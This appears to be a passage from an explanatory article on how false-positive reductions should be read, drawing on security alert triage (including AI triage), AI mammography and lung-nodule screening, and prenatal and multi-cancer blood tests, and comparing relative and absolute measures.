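The number of alerts left for people therefore fell by about 90%, the same percentage as each step in Axelsson's table. This was partly because a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, had scanned the center unusually heavily in 2018. But even after the fall, spending five minutes on every alert would take about 143 people working eight-hour days, so a team of nine can't be doing that.

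Yang and colleagues sorted the alerts from the later period by cause.

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 0.01% |
| Attacks that failed | 27% |
| Correct matches on justified activity | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

The 0.01% amounts to 1,114 alerts from three attacks, and 1,101 of them came from one break-in in November 2021. The attacker got into a database server through an account that had no password, and the break-in itself raised no alert. The alerts began at 3:44 a.m., when the attacker started using the server to scan other machines. An analyst recognized the attack and cut off the server at 7:11.

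Four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 could not be detected from the network alerts. Account holders, network administrators or other tools found them. A lower false-positive rate would not have put them in the alert queue.

### Alerts that are correct but unimportant

Nearly half the alerts were benign triggers, meaning that the detector correctly found what its rule describes but the organization had a good reason for the activity. About 2.7 million came from outside companies testing the center's defenses by arrangement. Another 1.4 million arose mostly because the center hosted websites with outside domain names for joint research projects. Yang and colleagues also include in this category 2.6 million notices of logging failures, which had nothing to do with attacks.

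A lower false-positive rate may not remove any of the alerts that are correct but unimportant. When a hired tester scans the network, an alert from a scan-detection rule is correct, and a more accurate detector would raise it just as reliably. Most public test data label traffic only as benign or as an attack. If such a scan is labeled "attack," flagging it counts as a correct detection, and developers who train a model on that label may end up with more unimportant alerts.

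Of the alerts left for people after automatic blocking, about 57% were benign triggers and nearly all the rest had an unknown cause. Even if every unknown alert were a mistake by the detector, a 90% cut in such mistakes would shrink the queue by only 39%, from about 13,800 alerts a day to 8,400. The actual effect would probably be smaller, because some of the unknown alerts may have been benign triggers or failed attacks.

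Removing benign triggers requires knowledge of the particular network. Yang and colleagues needed two of the center's analysts to help identify them, and nobody had properly documented some of the legitimate scanners. Once a team knows the cause, it can add an exclusion so that the rule doesn't raise an alert in that situation.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traces such exclusions through nine years of changes to Sigma, a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times. An estimated 87% of exclusions are still in force three years later. Each one may be sensible when written, but it narrows what the rule can detect. Like a higher threshold, an exclusion can lower false positives at the risk of missing more attacks.

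Better rules can avoid some of this trade-off. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) finds that rules cause significantly more work when they don't limit repeated alerts or don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. It also reports that a security center reduced its workload while maintaining coverage by following better design principles.

### Ranking and grouping

The benefit of a cut in false positives grows much more gradually if analysts read the most suspicious alerts first. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested a way of scoring alerts that needs little computing power. An alert scores higher if, for example, it comes from a severe rule, many other alerts involve the same machine within a minute, or several different rules fire for that machine within an hour. Analysts start with the highest-scoring alert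 and work down the list until they run out of time.

In one dataset with 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones, the top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of the true alerts. Sorting by the rules' severity levels alone would have put about 29 there, and a random tenth would have contained about four. Ranking removed no false positives, and about 95% of the alerts in the top tenth were still false, but a team with time to check only a tenth of the queue would have found almost every true alert.

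Seven of the eight datasets came from test networks with simulated users, but the method also worked very well on the eighth, which came from a real company. The best version scores each alert using the alerts that arrive before and after it, so analysts may have to wait half an hour for a score. About 1 in 200 alerts in this dataset were true, a much higher share than at the supercomputing center.

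Uetz and colleagues also collected results that security teams had reported after adopting similar methods. One team said its false-positive rate had fallen from 78% to 48%. That rate is almost certainly the share of alerts that were false, since a detector that flagged 78% of harmless activity would be useless. If the team lost no true alerts, the number of false ones fell by 74%, about twice the 38% relative reduction in the reported rate. Erbacher found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several different quantities, including the share of attacks missed, so a reader may need to check the formula before comparing two reductions.

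*A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) describes another approach, which is to combine related alerts so that analysts can deal with them together. The supercomputing center's monitoring tool already did this for scans. If an attacker scanned 200 machines, it raised one alert rather than 200. When Yang and colleagues undid the grouping, 14.4 million alerts became 49.5 million. Grouping can therefore cut alerts by a large percentage without making the detector more accurate. It can still save work, but the center's combined alerts left out which machines the attacker had scanned, and investigators later had to recover this from other logs.

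### Automated triage with AI

Triage is the first decision about whether an alert needs investigation. *CORTEX* (2025) describes earlier systems that learned from analysts' past decisions and automatically closed harmless alerts. It says these systems reduced workloads while missing few attacks. Researchers have since tested large language models, which can read an alert together with the surrounding evidence and explain their conclusions.

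*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 classified 98% of alerts correctly on one small test set and 97% on another. It recognized all 80 false alerts across the two, but missed 4% of the real attacks in the first and one of the five in the second. Real attacks made up half of the first set and a seventh of the second. High accuracy means little in a queue where real attacks are rare. Someone who closed every alert at the supercomputing center without reading it would have been right about 99.99% of the time, assuming none of the alerts of unknown cause were successful attacks.

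*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a less encouraging test, in which a language model reviewed alerts that a detection system had already combined from several sources. The model cut false positives by about 90%, from 32.7 a day to roughly 3, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which evidence of an attack was visible to it. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the system had detected no longer had any alert in the queue.

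This is a particularly bad trade because the starting number was so low. At five minutes each, 32.7 false alerts a day take less than three hours, so one analyst could already have read them all. The 90% cut saved about two and a half hours a day and lost at least three in ten of the detected attacks. A team facing 13,800 alerts a day might reasonably accept some losses of this kind, because it would leave most of them unread anyway.

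Ndichu, Ozawa and colleagues (2026), in *STRAL*, tested a screening program that keeps learning as analysts label more alerts. In two small tests, false positives fell from 14 to 11 (21%) and from 6 to 5 (17%). In a much larger test, a more cautious version of the program reduced them from 522 to 471. This was a cut of only 10%, but it removed 51 false alarms, compared with three and one in the small tests. The cautious version also missed two attack alerts that the original version had caught. In a fourth test, the standard version caught a larger number of important alerts overall but raised false positives by 151%.

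AI can also help analysts investigate each alert faster, without closing any alerts itself. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, spent 14 months in a university's security center and built an assistant that gathers evidence and drafts a report for an analyst to check. They estimate that it cut the time its heaviest users spent on each case by 30% to 50%. With that saving, an analyst who handles 12 alerts an hour would handle 17 to 24, which would help an overloaded team as much as cutting its queue by 30% to 50%. The estimate is rough because it relies on analysts' own accounts of how long the work took before, and because the analysts chose which cases to give the assistant.

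Analysts kept at least part of the assistant's text in 91% of the 108 cases, but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. The assistant was unsure about 40 alerts, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same sign of a "tunnel," a connection that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Such connections can look suspicious, but the analysts knew that students at the university often set them up.

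## AI reading of mammograms and lung scans

Cancer screening programs, like security teams, search for a few real cases among many harmless ones. Radiologists find cancer in fewer than 1 in 100 women who have a routine mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A false positive means the program recalls a healthy woman for more images and perhaps a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for testing. Studies of AI systems that read mammograms have reported changes in false positives ranging from a 32% cut to a 19% increase. On lung scans, where the starting rate is much higher, one system achieved a 39% cut.

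### One system in two countries

McKinney, Godbole and colleagues (2020), in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, tested an early Google system on stored mammograms from the United States and Britain. They compared its decisions with radiologists' original decisions about the same women. Two people read each mammogram in Britain, and the British figures below use the first reader's decisions.

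| | Radiologists' false-positive rate | AI system's false-positive rate | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19.2% | 13.5% | 5.7 points | 30% |
| Britain | 7.1% | 5.9% | 1.2 points | 17% |

The system would have prevented false alarms for 57 of every 1,000 healthy American women and 12 of every 1,000 healthy British women. The British sample was representative of ordinary screening, but the American one included extra cancer cases, so its radiologists' error rate may not match that of a typical American clinic.

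The main defence of relative measures is that they carry over from one population to another better than absolute ones. Deeks (2002), in *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic for meta-analysis of clinical trials with binary outcomes*, examined 551 systematic reviews of medical trials and found that, on average, relative effects varied less from trial to trial than absolute effects. If the same were true of detectors, a hospital could apply a published percentage cut to its own false-positive rate and estimate how many false alarms it would avoid.

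As a small test of this, the table shows what someone who knew only one country's result would have predicted for the other.

| | Prediction from the relative cut | Prediction from the absolute cut | Measured reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, from the American result | 2.1 points | 5.7 points | 1.2 points |
| United States, from the British result | 3.2 points | 1.2 points | 5.7 points |

The relative cut predicts better both times but is still wrong by a factor of almost two, compared with nearly five for the absolute cut. A British planner who relied on the absolute cut would have expected the system to eliminate about four fifths of all false positives.

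Relative measures carry over well between the two countries only if they describe the errors. In McKinney and colleagues' results, specificity rose from 80.8% to 86.5% in the United States, a relative increase of 7%, and from 92.9% to 94.1% in Britain, a relative increase of 1.3%. These relative increases differ by a factor of more than five, so they carry over even less well than the absolute reductions in false positives. Deeks found a similar asymmetry in trials of preventive treatments, where the relative reduction in the bad outcome best matched how the benefit varied with patients' starting risk.

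### A later version in Britain

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested an updated version of the Google system on mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. Its false-positive rate was 5.7%, close to the earlier version's 5.9%. But the first readers' rate was only 4.8%, so the updated system produced 19% more false positives than they did, whereas the earlier version had produced 17% fewer than the first readers it was compared with.

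The women, the screening services and the software were all different, so the similarity between 5.7% and 5.9% may be a coincidence. But it illustrates a weakness in applying Deeks's argument to detectors. A drug acts on a risk the patient already has, and it can plausibly remove a third of that risk whether it is high or low. An AI system that replaces a radiologist makes its own mistakes at its own rate rather than removing a share of the radiologist's, so the percentage cut depends on how many mistakes the radiologist was making.

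In Kelly and colleagues' data, the system would have recalled 7.1% of women attending for the first time, while the first readers recalled 11.8%, a cut of about 40%. Among returning women, the system's recall rate works out at roughly 6.4% and the readers' at 4.5%, an increase of about 40%. These figures include women who did have cancer, but most recalls in both groups were false alarms. Radiologists can compare a returning woman's mammogram with her earlier ones, which makes them much less likely to recall her unnecessarily. The system examined only the four standard images from the current visit, and its recall rate was similar in both groups.

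Recall rates depend on the system's threshold too. Kelly and colleagues also ran the system at 12 live screening sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its thresholds using mammograms from about 2016, and by late 2023 the machines, the patients and the radiologists' habits had changed. The system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service, compared with 3.8% for the first reader, and 12.3% at the other, compared with 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the thresholds, and the same software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, relative cuts of 41% and 19%.

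Kelly and colleagues warn that specificity can hide differences that matter to patients. Before the study, they had decided to call the system "noninferior", or not meaningfully worse than a first reader, if its specificity was lower by less than five percentage points. The actual drop, from 95.2% to 94.3%, was well within that margin. With so many women in the study, a system with a specificity of 90.5% could also have passed, even though it would have recalled almost twice as many healthy women as the first readers did. Five points is small compared with 95% but larger than the readers' entire 4.8% false-positive rate, so in this case the absolute difference can make a large rise in false positives look minor.

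### The Swedish trial

In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI. The AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists still decided whom to recall, so the trial measured how AI changed the whole screening process rather than how accurate the AI was alone.

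An interim safety analysis came out in 2023. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for all the women, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results after two years of follow-up. The first four rows of the table come from the 2025 report and the last from the 2026 report. The false positives are the recalls minus the cancers found.

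| | With AI (53,043 women) | Without AI (52,872 women) | Relative change | Absolute change per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 29% more | 1.4 more |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 | 8% more | 1.5 more |
| False positives | 772 | 765 | 1% more | 0.1 more |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44% fewer | 920 fewer |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | 12% fewer | 0.2 fewer |

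The interim analysis had already found the 44% cut in readings but a smaller gain in detection. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review of the field, gives the interim detection rates as 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a 20% increase.

Interval cancers are cancers found after a clear mammogram, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Some were already present when the radiologists looked, and others grew later. Screening did not detect them, so a drop in their number is not a drop in false positives, although a reader who sees "12% fewer" in a headline about AI screening could easily take it to mean fewer false alarms.

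*AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), the journal's press release as published by ecancer, states that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. The rate fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, or about one fewer interval cancer for every 4,700 women. This small difference is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

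Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening led to at least 20% more interval cancers than ordinary screening. The upper end of the confidence interval is an 18% increase, so they could narrowly rule that out. This result is useful to a hospital that wants to save radiologists' time without missing more cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

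The press release also gives larger percentages for particular kinds of interval cancer: 16% fewer invasive cancers, 21% fewer large ones and 27% fewer of aggressive types. These are differences of 14, 10 and 16 women, and the groups overlap. Gommers and colleagues present the comparisons as descriptive. When researchers divide a small number of cases into smaller groups, a difference of a few women can be a large percentage.

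The evidence for better detection is much stronger. With AI, screening caught 338 of the 420 cancers found by the end of follow-up, a sensitivity of 80.5%. Without it, screening caught 262 of 355, or 73.8%. The press release calls this "a 9% increase", which is correct as a relative change, but the absolute rise is 6.7 percentage points. The same result could also be reported as a 26% fall in the share of cancers missed, from 26.2% to 19.5%.

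That 26% is more than twice the 12% fall in interval cancers, though both describe the same missed cases. The two figures differ because screening with AI found 76 more cancers, which raised the total in that group. The groups were nearly the same size and should develop similar numbers of cancers over time. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have harmed anyone. About 23 of the 76 were in situ cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, although roughly half of those were high-grade. Later screening rounds should clarify how many of the 76 were worth finding early.

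The false-positive rate hardly changed. The press release gives rates of 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without, which works out to a relative increase of 7%. Before rounding, the rates were 1.455% and 1.447%, a relative difference of less than 1%. When both rates are small, rounding them to one decimal place can produce most of the apparent relative change.

The positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who had cancer, rose from 25.5% to 30.5%, a relative increase of 19%, because screening found more cancers while recalling about the same number of healthy women. If a vendor reports only a higher predictive value, a buyer can't assume fewer false alarms.

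The 44% cut in readings is also large in absolute terms, at about 920 fewer readings for every 1,000 women. It isn't a 44% cut in all of radiologists' work, though, because they also have to examine the women they recall and settle disagreements. Kelly and colleagues estimated that if AI replaced the second reader in Britain, ordinary readings would fall by 46%, or about 116,000, while readings to settle disagreements, called arbitration, would rise by 60%, or about 4,700. The rise is larger as a percentage but much smaller in number. Counting each arbitration reading as five ordinary ones, the researchers estimated a 32% saving in reading time.

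Other European programs have reported different changes in false positives. According to the same review that gives the interim Swedish figures, the rate in Denmark's program fell from 2.39% to 1.63% after AI was introduced, a relative cut of 32%. In a German study of about 463,000 women, recalls that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis work out at 30.7 per 1,000 with AI and 32.6 without, a cut of 6%. Neither study randomized the women, and the programs used AI in different ways, so it is hard to say why the results differ. A hospital that expects the Danish reduction could see none, as in the Swedish figures.

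### Lung nodules and a high starting rate

Lung screening produces far more doubtful findings than mammography. Doctors offer low-dose CT scans, which build a three-dimensional image from X-rays, to people at high risk of lung cancer, mostly heavy smokers. The scans often show nodules, small round or oval growths. Most are benign, but a doctor who can't tell whether a nodule is cancerous may order another scan within months.

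In *External test of a deep learning algorithm for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk*, Antonissen, Venkadesh and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system that estimates the probability that a nodule is cancerous. They had trained it on American data and used scans from earlier screening trials in Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium for the test. For nodules 5 to 15 millimeters across, the system rated 68.1% of benign cases as low risk, compared with 47.4% for an older risk formula called PanCan.

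A benign case that the model doesn't rate as low risk is a false positive. The false-positive rate was 52.6% with PanCan and 31.9% with AI, a relative reduction of 39.4% and an absolute reduction of 20.7 percentage points. For every 1,000 benign cases, the AI system would raise 207 fewer false alarms than PanCan. The relative reduction doesn't exaggerate the gain here because PanCan flagged more than half of the benign cases.

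Radboudumc's *AI supports lung cancer screening* (2025), a news item from the Dutch hospital where the researchers developed the system, reported a forty percent cut in false positives "in lung cancer screening" without giving either rate. The 39.4% cut applies only to nodules of 5–15 mm. According to RSNA's *Deep Learning Model Estimates Cancer Risk of Lung Nodules* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the researchers chose this range because such nodules are hard to diagnose and often need follow-up. Nodules of this size made up 2,086 of the 7,614 benign nodules in the full sample. Across nodules of all sizes, the AI system and PanCan were about equally good at separating benign nodules from cancers diagnosed within a year.

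A 39.4% cut in flagged nodules does not necessarily mean that 39.4% fewer people need another scan. The "benign cases" are most likely nodules, and the 4,146 people in the full sample had almost two nodules each on average. A patient with two benign nodules avoids follow-up only if the model rates both as low risk. The researchers compared the models by nodule and by participant, and the participant count is more useful for planning a screening program.

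Antonissen and colleagues compared the two models at thresholds that caught every cancer diagnosed within one year of the scan. This is a fair comparison, since neither model can reduce its false positives by missing more of those cancers. But each model's threshold then depends on whichever of those cancers it scored lowest. If PanCan gave one unusual cancer a very low score, its threshold would have to drop to catch it, and many benign nodules would become false positives. A single different patient could therefore noticeably change the 39.4% figure.

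The researchers could also find these thresholds only because they already knew which nodules were cancers. A hospital has to choose its threshold in advance, and the same setting might miss a cancer in its own patients. According to Radboudumc's news item, the AI system still detected all cancers, but the published result covers only those diagnosed within a year. Antonissen has called for prospective validation, in which researchers test the system on new patients as they come in.

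PanCan is a realistic model to compare against. It calculates risk from facts such as the patient's age, sex and family history and the nodule's size, type and location. According to *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol*, which explains the rules for Australia's lung screening program, several existing guidelines and programs use it, including one run by England's National Health Service. But RSNA notes that most current screening programs rely on the size, type and growth of nodules. Those programs may have a different false-positive rate from PanCan's, so the AI's percentage reduction compared with them may also be different.

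Peeters, Obreja and colleagues compared a different AI system with 65 radiologists in *Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation*. The system produced 20% fewer false positives than the radiologists at the same sensitivity, about half the relative reduction that Antonissen and colleagues found against PanCan. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Peeters and colleagues matched the benign nodules to the cancers by size, which makes the task harder.

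Antonissen and colleagues also ran a size-matched test. They measured the AUC, which is how often a model gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen benign nodule. Their system's AUC was 0.79 and PanCan's was 0.60. In Peeters and colleagues' test, the AI system's AUC was 0.78 and the radiologists' average was 0.70. The two AI systems did almost equally well, but PanCan did much worse than the radiologists. Size matching probably lowers PanCan's AUC more than the radiologists', because size is one of PanCan's main inputs.

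### Weighing false alarms against cancers found

Neither the relative nor the absolute reduction measures how much a false alarm matters compared with a missed cancer. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision Curve Analysis*, proposed a measure called net benefit that puts both on one scale. If a test examines N cases, then

net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / N

The weight w is the harm of one false positive as a fraction of the benefit of finding one cancer. To choose it, Vickers and Elkin ask at what probability of cancer a doctor or patient would be undecided about further tests. For example, a doctor might order a follow-up scan only if a nodule has more than a 5% chance of being cancer. At exactly 5%, there are 19 benign nodules for every cancer. The doctor therefore considers finding one cancer worth 19 unnecessary scans, so w is 1/19.

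If two models catch the same number of cancers, the true positives cancel out when one net benefit is subtracted from the other. With p for the share of nodules that are cancers, and f for the false-positive rate as before, what remains is

gain in net benefit = w × (1−p) × (old f − new f)

The last factor in the formula is the absolute reduction, and the relative reduction doesn't appear. The table applies the doctor's weight of 1/19 to 1,000 benign nodules. Its first row uses the measured lung rates, and the other rows use invented rates for comparison.

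| False-positive rate | Relative reduction | Fewer false positives | Worth as much as finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.6% → 31.9% | 39% | 207 | 11 more cancers |
| 5.26% → 3.19% | 39% | 21 | 1 more cancer |
| 0.526% → 0.319% | 39% | 2 | 0.1 more cancers |
| 25.0% → 4.3% | 83% | 207 | 11 more cancers |

The first three rows have the same relative reduction, but the gain shrinks by a factor of ten from one row to the next. The last row has more than twice the relative reduction of the first but the same gain. The rates in the third row are close to those of some blood tests for cancer, which are used so widely that a small gain per thousand people can still add up.

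The value of the reduction depends heavily on the chosen weight. A doctor who would order a scan for a nodule with a 1% chance of cancer accepts 99 unnecessary scans to find one cancer, and would value the measured reduction as much as finding about two more cancers. A doctor with a 10% cutoff would value it as much as finding 23 more. Patients may weigh the anxiety and radiation from another scan differently from their doctors. For any given weight, doubling the absolute reduction doubles its value.

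The calculation for the lung scans assumes that the two models catch the same cancers, but Antonissen and colleagues ensured this only for cancers diagnosed within a year. If one model also flagged more of the slower-growing cancers, its net benefit would be higher than an estimate based on false positives alone.

A detector that finds more cancers can be worth having even if it raises more false alarms. In Kelly and colleagues' British data, the AI system flagged 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first readers, and it falsely flagged about nine more healthy women per 1,000. That is roughly five extra false positives for each extra cancer. By Vickers and Elkin's measure, the system does better than the first readers if the benefit of finding a cancer outweighs the harm of about five unnecessary recalls. Many screening programs would probably accept that ratio, since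 the first readers already flagged about six healthy women for every cancer.

The true trade-off may be less favorable, because the extra cancers include some that doctors diagnosed only months or years after the mammogram. The system flagged 25% of the cancers that appeared between screenings, but it marked the right spot in only 58% of those. Doctors who recalled the other women might have examined the wrong place and sent them home.

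## Blood tests for rare conditions, where a fraction of a point matters

Mammograms and lung scans produce so many false positives that cutting the rate by a tenth of a percentage point would hardly be noticeable. In a blood test for a rare condition, a cut that small can determine whether a positive result is more likely to be right than wrong. The relative reduction is then more informative for a patient than the absolute reduction, which looks trivial.

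### Screening for Down syndrome

A pregnant woman's blood contains short fragments of DNA from the pregnancy, called cell-free DNA. A fetus with Down syndrome has a third copy of chromosome 21, so a laboratory can look for a slight excess of fragments from that chromosome. The older method, standard screening, combines an ultrasound measurement of the fluid at the back of the fetus's neck with measurements of certain substances in the mother's blood. Neither method gives a diagnosis, so after a positive result a doctor can offer an invasive test such as amniocentesis, which takes fluid from around the fetus and carries a small risk of miscarriage.

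*Cell-free DNA analysis for noninvasive examination of trisomy* (Norton et al., 2015) compared the two methods at 35 centers in several countries. Every woman had both tests at 10 to 14 weeks of pregnancy. The women received only the standard results, so the DNA results could not influence their care. Genetic tests or an examination of the newborn later showed which pregnancies were affected. The researchers had complete results for 15,841 women, 38 of whom were carrying a fetus with Down syndrome. The false positive counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

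| | Standard screening | DNA test |
|---|---|---|
| Affected pregnancies found | 30 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| False-positive rate | 5.4% | 0.06% |
| False positives | about 850 | 9 |
| Positive predictive value | 3.4% | 80.9% |

The DNA test cut the false-positive rate by 98.9%, or 5.34 percentage points. In 100,000 pregnancies with the same base rate, false alarms would fall from about 5,390 to 60. If every woman with a false alarm chose an invasive test, the DNA test would prevent about 5,330 procedures. If only half did, it would still prevent nearly 2,700.

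This cut is large in both relative and absolute terms, but the absolute figure doesn't explain the jump in predictive value. Suppose the DNA test had instead lowered the false-positive rate from 20% to 14.66%. That is also a cut of 5.34 points and would prevent just as many false alarms, but the predictive value would rise only from 1.2% to 1.6%, even if both tests caught every case. In the trial, the odds that a positive result was real went from about 28 to 1 against to 4 to 1 in favor, a 120-fold improvement. Better sensitivity contributed a factor of about 1.3, and the rest came from dividing the false-positive rate by about 95.

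The predictive value of 80.9% is based on only 47 positive results, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 66.7% to 90.9%. Even so, the gap between 3.4% and 80.9% is far too large to be due to chance. Ariosa Diagnostics, which developed a DNA test of this kind, helped fund the trial.

### The same kind of test for rarer conditions

Laboratories soon began using cell-free DNA to look for microdeletions, which are small missing pieces of a chromosome and are each much rarer than Down syndrome. The US Food and Drug Administration's April 2022 warning, *Genetic Non-Invasive Prenatal Screening Tests May Have False Results*, gives a predictive value of about 90% for Down syndrome but between 2% and 30% for microdeletions, depending on the condition. Some people had ended pregnancies based on screening results that no diagnostic test had confirmed.

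Many laboratories advertised the tests as "reliable" and "highly accurate", but the rarer the condition, the less likely a positive result is to be correct. The table shows an invented test at different base rates. The test always catches every case and has a false-positive rate of 0.06%, the same as the DNA test for Down syndrome.

| Base rate | True positives per 100,000 pregnancies | False positives per 100,000 | Positive predictive value |
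|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 417 (Down syndrome in the trial) | 240 | 60 | 80% |
| 1 in 1,500 | 67 | 60 | 53% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 5 | 60 | 8% |

For the rarest condition to have a predictive value of 80%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.06% to about 1 in 80,000. That is a relative cut of 98%, close to what the DNA test achieved for Down syndrome, but an absolute cut of less than 0.06 percentage points. It would raise the share of positive results that are correct from one in 13 to four in five. It would also prevent about 59 false alarms per 100,000 pregnancies, and someone who judged the improvement by that number alone would probably dismiss it.

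Researchers have made similar calculations for the 22q11.2 deletion, a missing piece of chromosome 22 that causes DiGeorge syndrome. Children with the syndrome often have heart defects and delayed development. Bevilacqua and colleagues, in *Performance of a targeted cell-free DNA prenatal test for 22q11.2 deletion* (2021), estimate that a positive result from their test would be right 12.2% of the time in the general pregnant population if specificity were 99.5%, and 41.1% if it were 99.9%. A brochure could describe both specificities as "over 99%", even though the false-positive rate is five times as high at 99.5% as at 99.9%.

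### A cut of 0.11 points

Dar, Jacobsson and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-free DNA screening for prenatal detection of 22q11.2 deletion syndrome*, measured what happens when a laboratory improves its test for the same deletion. They followed 18,289 pregnancies and checked each result against a genetic sample from the fetus or newborn. The samples showed the deletion in 12 pregnancies, or 1 in 1,524.

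The laboratory later developed a new version of its test that used a neural network to separate the genetic signal from noise and sequenced the DNA of apparently high-risk samples again in more depth. The researchers evaluated this version on the same pregnancies, without telling the laboratory the outcomes.

| | Original test | Updated test |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions found | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
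| False positives | 29 | 9 |
| False-positive rate | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| Positive predictive value | 23.7% | 52.6% |

The updated test lowered the false positive rate by 0.11 percentage points, which removed 20 false alarms from more than 18,000 pregnancies. This absolute reduction was about one fiftieth of the one for Down syndrome, but the relative reduction was 69%. The chance that a woman with a positive result was carrying a fetus with the deletion rose from about one in four with the original test to about even with the updated one. The updated test also found one more deletion, so it didn't reduce false alarms by missing more cases.

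For a clinic, the practical saving is small. Only 21 of the 38 women with positive results from the original test had an invasive test during pregnancy, so 20 fewer false positives might mean about 11 fewer procedures. The improvement matters mostly to the few women who get a positive result, especially any who might act on it without a diagnostic test. Even with the updated test, nearly half of the women with positive results would be carrying a fetus without the deletion, so women with positive results would still need a diagnostic test.

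The predictive values are imprecise because they rest on only 12 affected pregnancies. Their confidence intervals are 11% to 40% for the original test and 29% to 76% for the updated one. The fall in false positives is much more certain because it comes from comparing the two tests on thousands of unaffected pregnancies. Natera, the company that ran the tests, sponsored the study.

Deeper sequencing also helped in an earlier study by Martin and colleagues. The review *Validity and Utility of Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing for Copy Number Variations* reports that it raised the predictive value from 15.7% to 44.2% for the 22q11.2 deletion, and from 5.2% to 31.7% for four other conditions combined. If the revised test still found all the same cases, false positives fell by about 76% and 88%.

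A higher predictive value doesn't always mean a better test. *Positive cfDNA screening results for 22q11.2 deletion syndrome* reports predictive values of about 91% to 99% at a single laboratory. About half of the women with positive results there also had abnormal ultrasound findings, which make the deletion more likely even without a DNA test. In studies described in the review where the overall predictive value was 18%, it was only 4.9% among women whose ultrasound had shown nothing unusual before the blood test. A laboratory that tests mostly high-risk pregnancies can therefore publish a high predictive value that doesn't apply to women with normal ultrasounds.

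### One blood test for many cancers

Galleri, a blood test from the American company GRAIL, screens people without symptoms for cancer. Cells attach chemical tags (methyl groups) to their DNA, and cancer changes the pattern. The test searches fragments of DNA in the blood for patterns shared by more than 50 types of cancer, then predicts where in the body the cancer started. Cancer of any type is much more common in older adults than a microdeletion is in a fetus, but nearly 99 in 100 people who take the test don't have cancer.

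In the first PATHFINDER study, *Blood-based tests for multicancer early detection (PATHFINDER)*, Schrag and colleagues (2023) gave the test to adults aged 50 or over at seven American health networks. *The Terminator*, a commentary on the test, reports that 92 people tested positive and doctors confirmed cancer in 35 of them, a positive predictive value of 38%. A letter from GRAIL (2024) gives 43.1%. The figures differ because the researchers also ran the blood samples through a refined version of the test.

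PATHFINDER 2 was about five times larger. *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Nabavizadeh, McDonnell and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 32,007 people in the United States and Canada. Of the 287 who tested positive, 173 were diagnosed with cancer within a year and 114 were not. The test missed another 267 people who were diagnosed with cancer in that year.

The NHS-Galleri trial in England offered volunteers aged 50 to 77 three tests, a year apart. The accuracy figures in the last row of the table come from the trial's *How accurate was the test?* The cancer rates in the table, and the sensitivity of the refined test in PATHFINDER, are calculated from the other published figures.

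| Study | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Cancer rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATHFINDER, early version | 0.9% | 29% | 1.8% | 38% |
| PATHFINDER, refined version | 0.5% | about 20% | 1.8% | 43.1% |
| PATHFINDER 2 | 0.36% | 39.3% | 1.4% | 60.3% |
| NHS-Galleri | 0.45% | 30.7% | about 1.5% | 52.0% |

The false-positive rates in the table all lie within about half a point of one another, while the predictive values range from 38% to 60%. Sensitivity and the cancer rate also vary, so that range does not reflect the false-positive rate alone.

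### What a tenth of a point does

PATHFINDER 2 included 440 people with cancer and 31,567 without. If a better version of the test lowered the false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points and found the same 173 cancers, about 32 fewer people would get a false alarm, and the positive predictive value would rise from 60.3% to 67.7%. If the rate instead rose by 0.1 points, the predictive value would fall to 54.3%.

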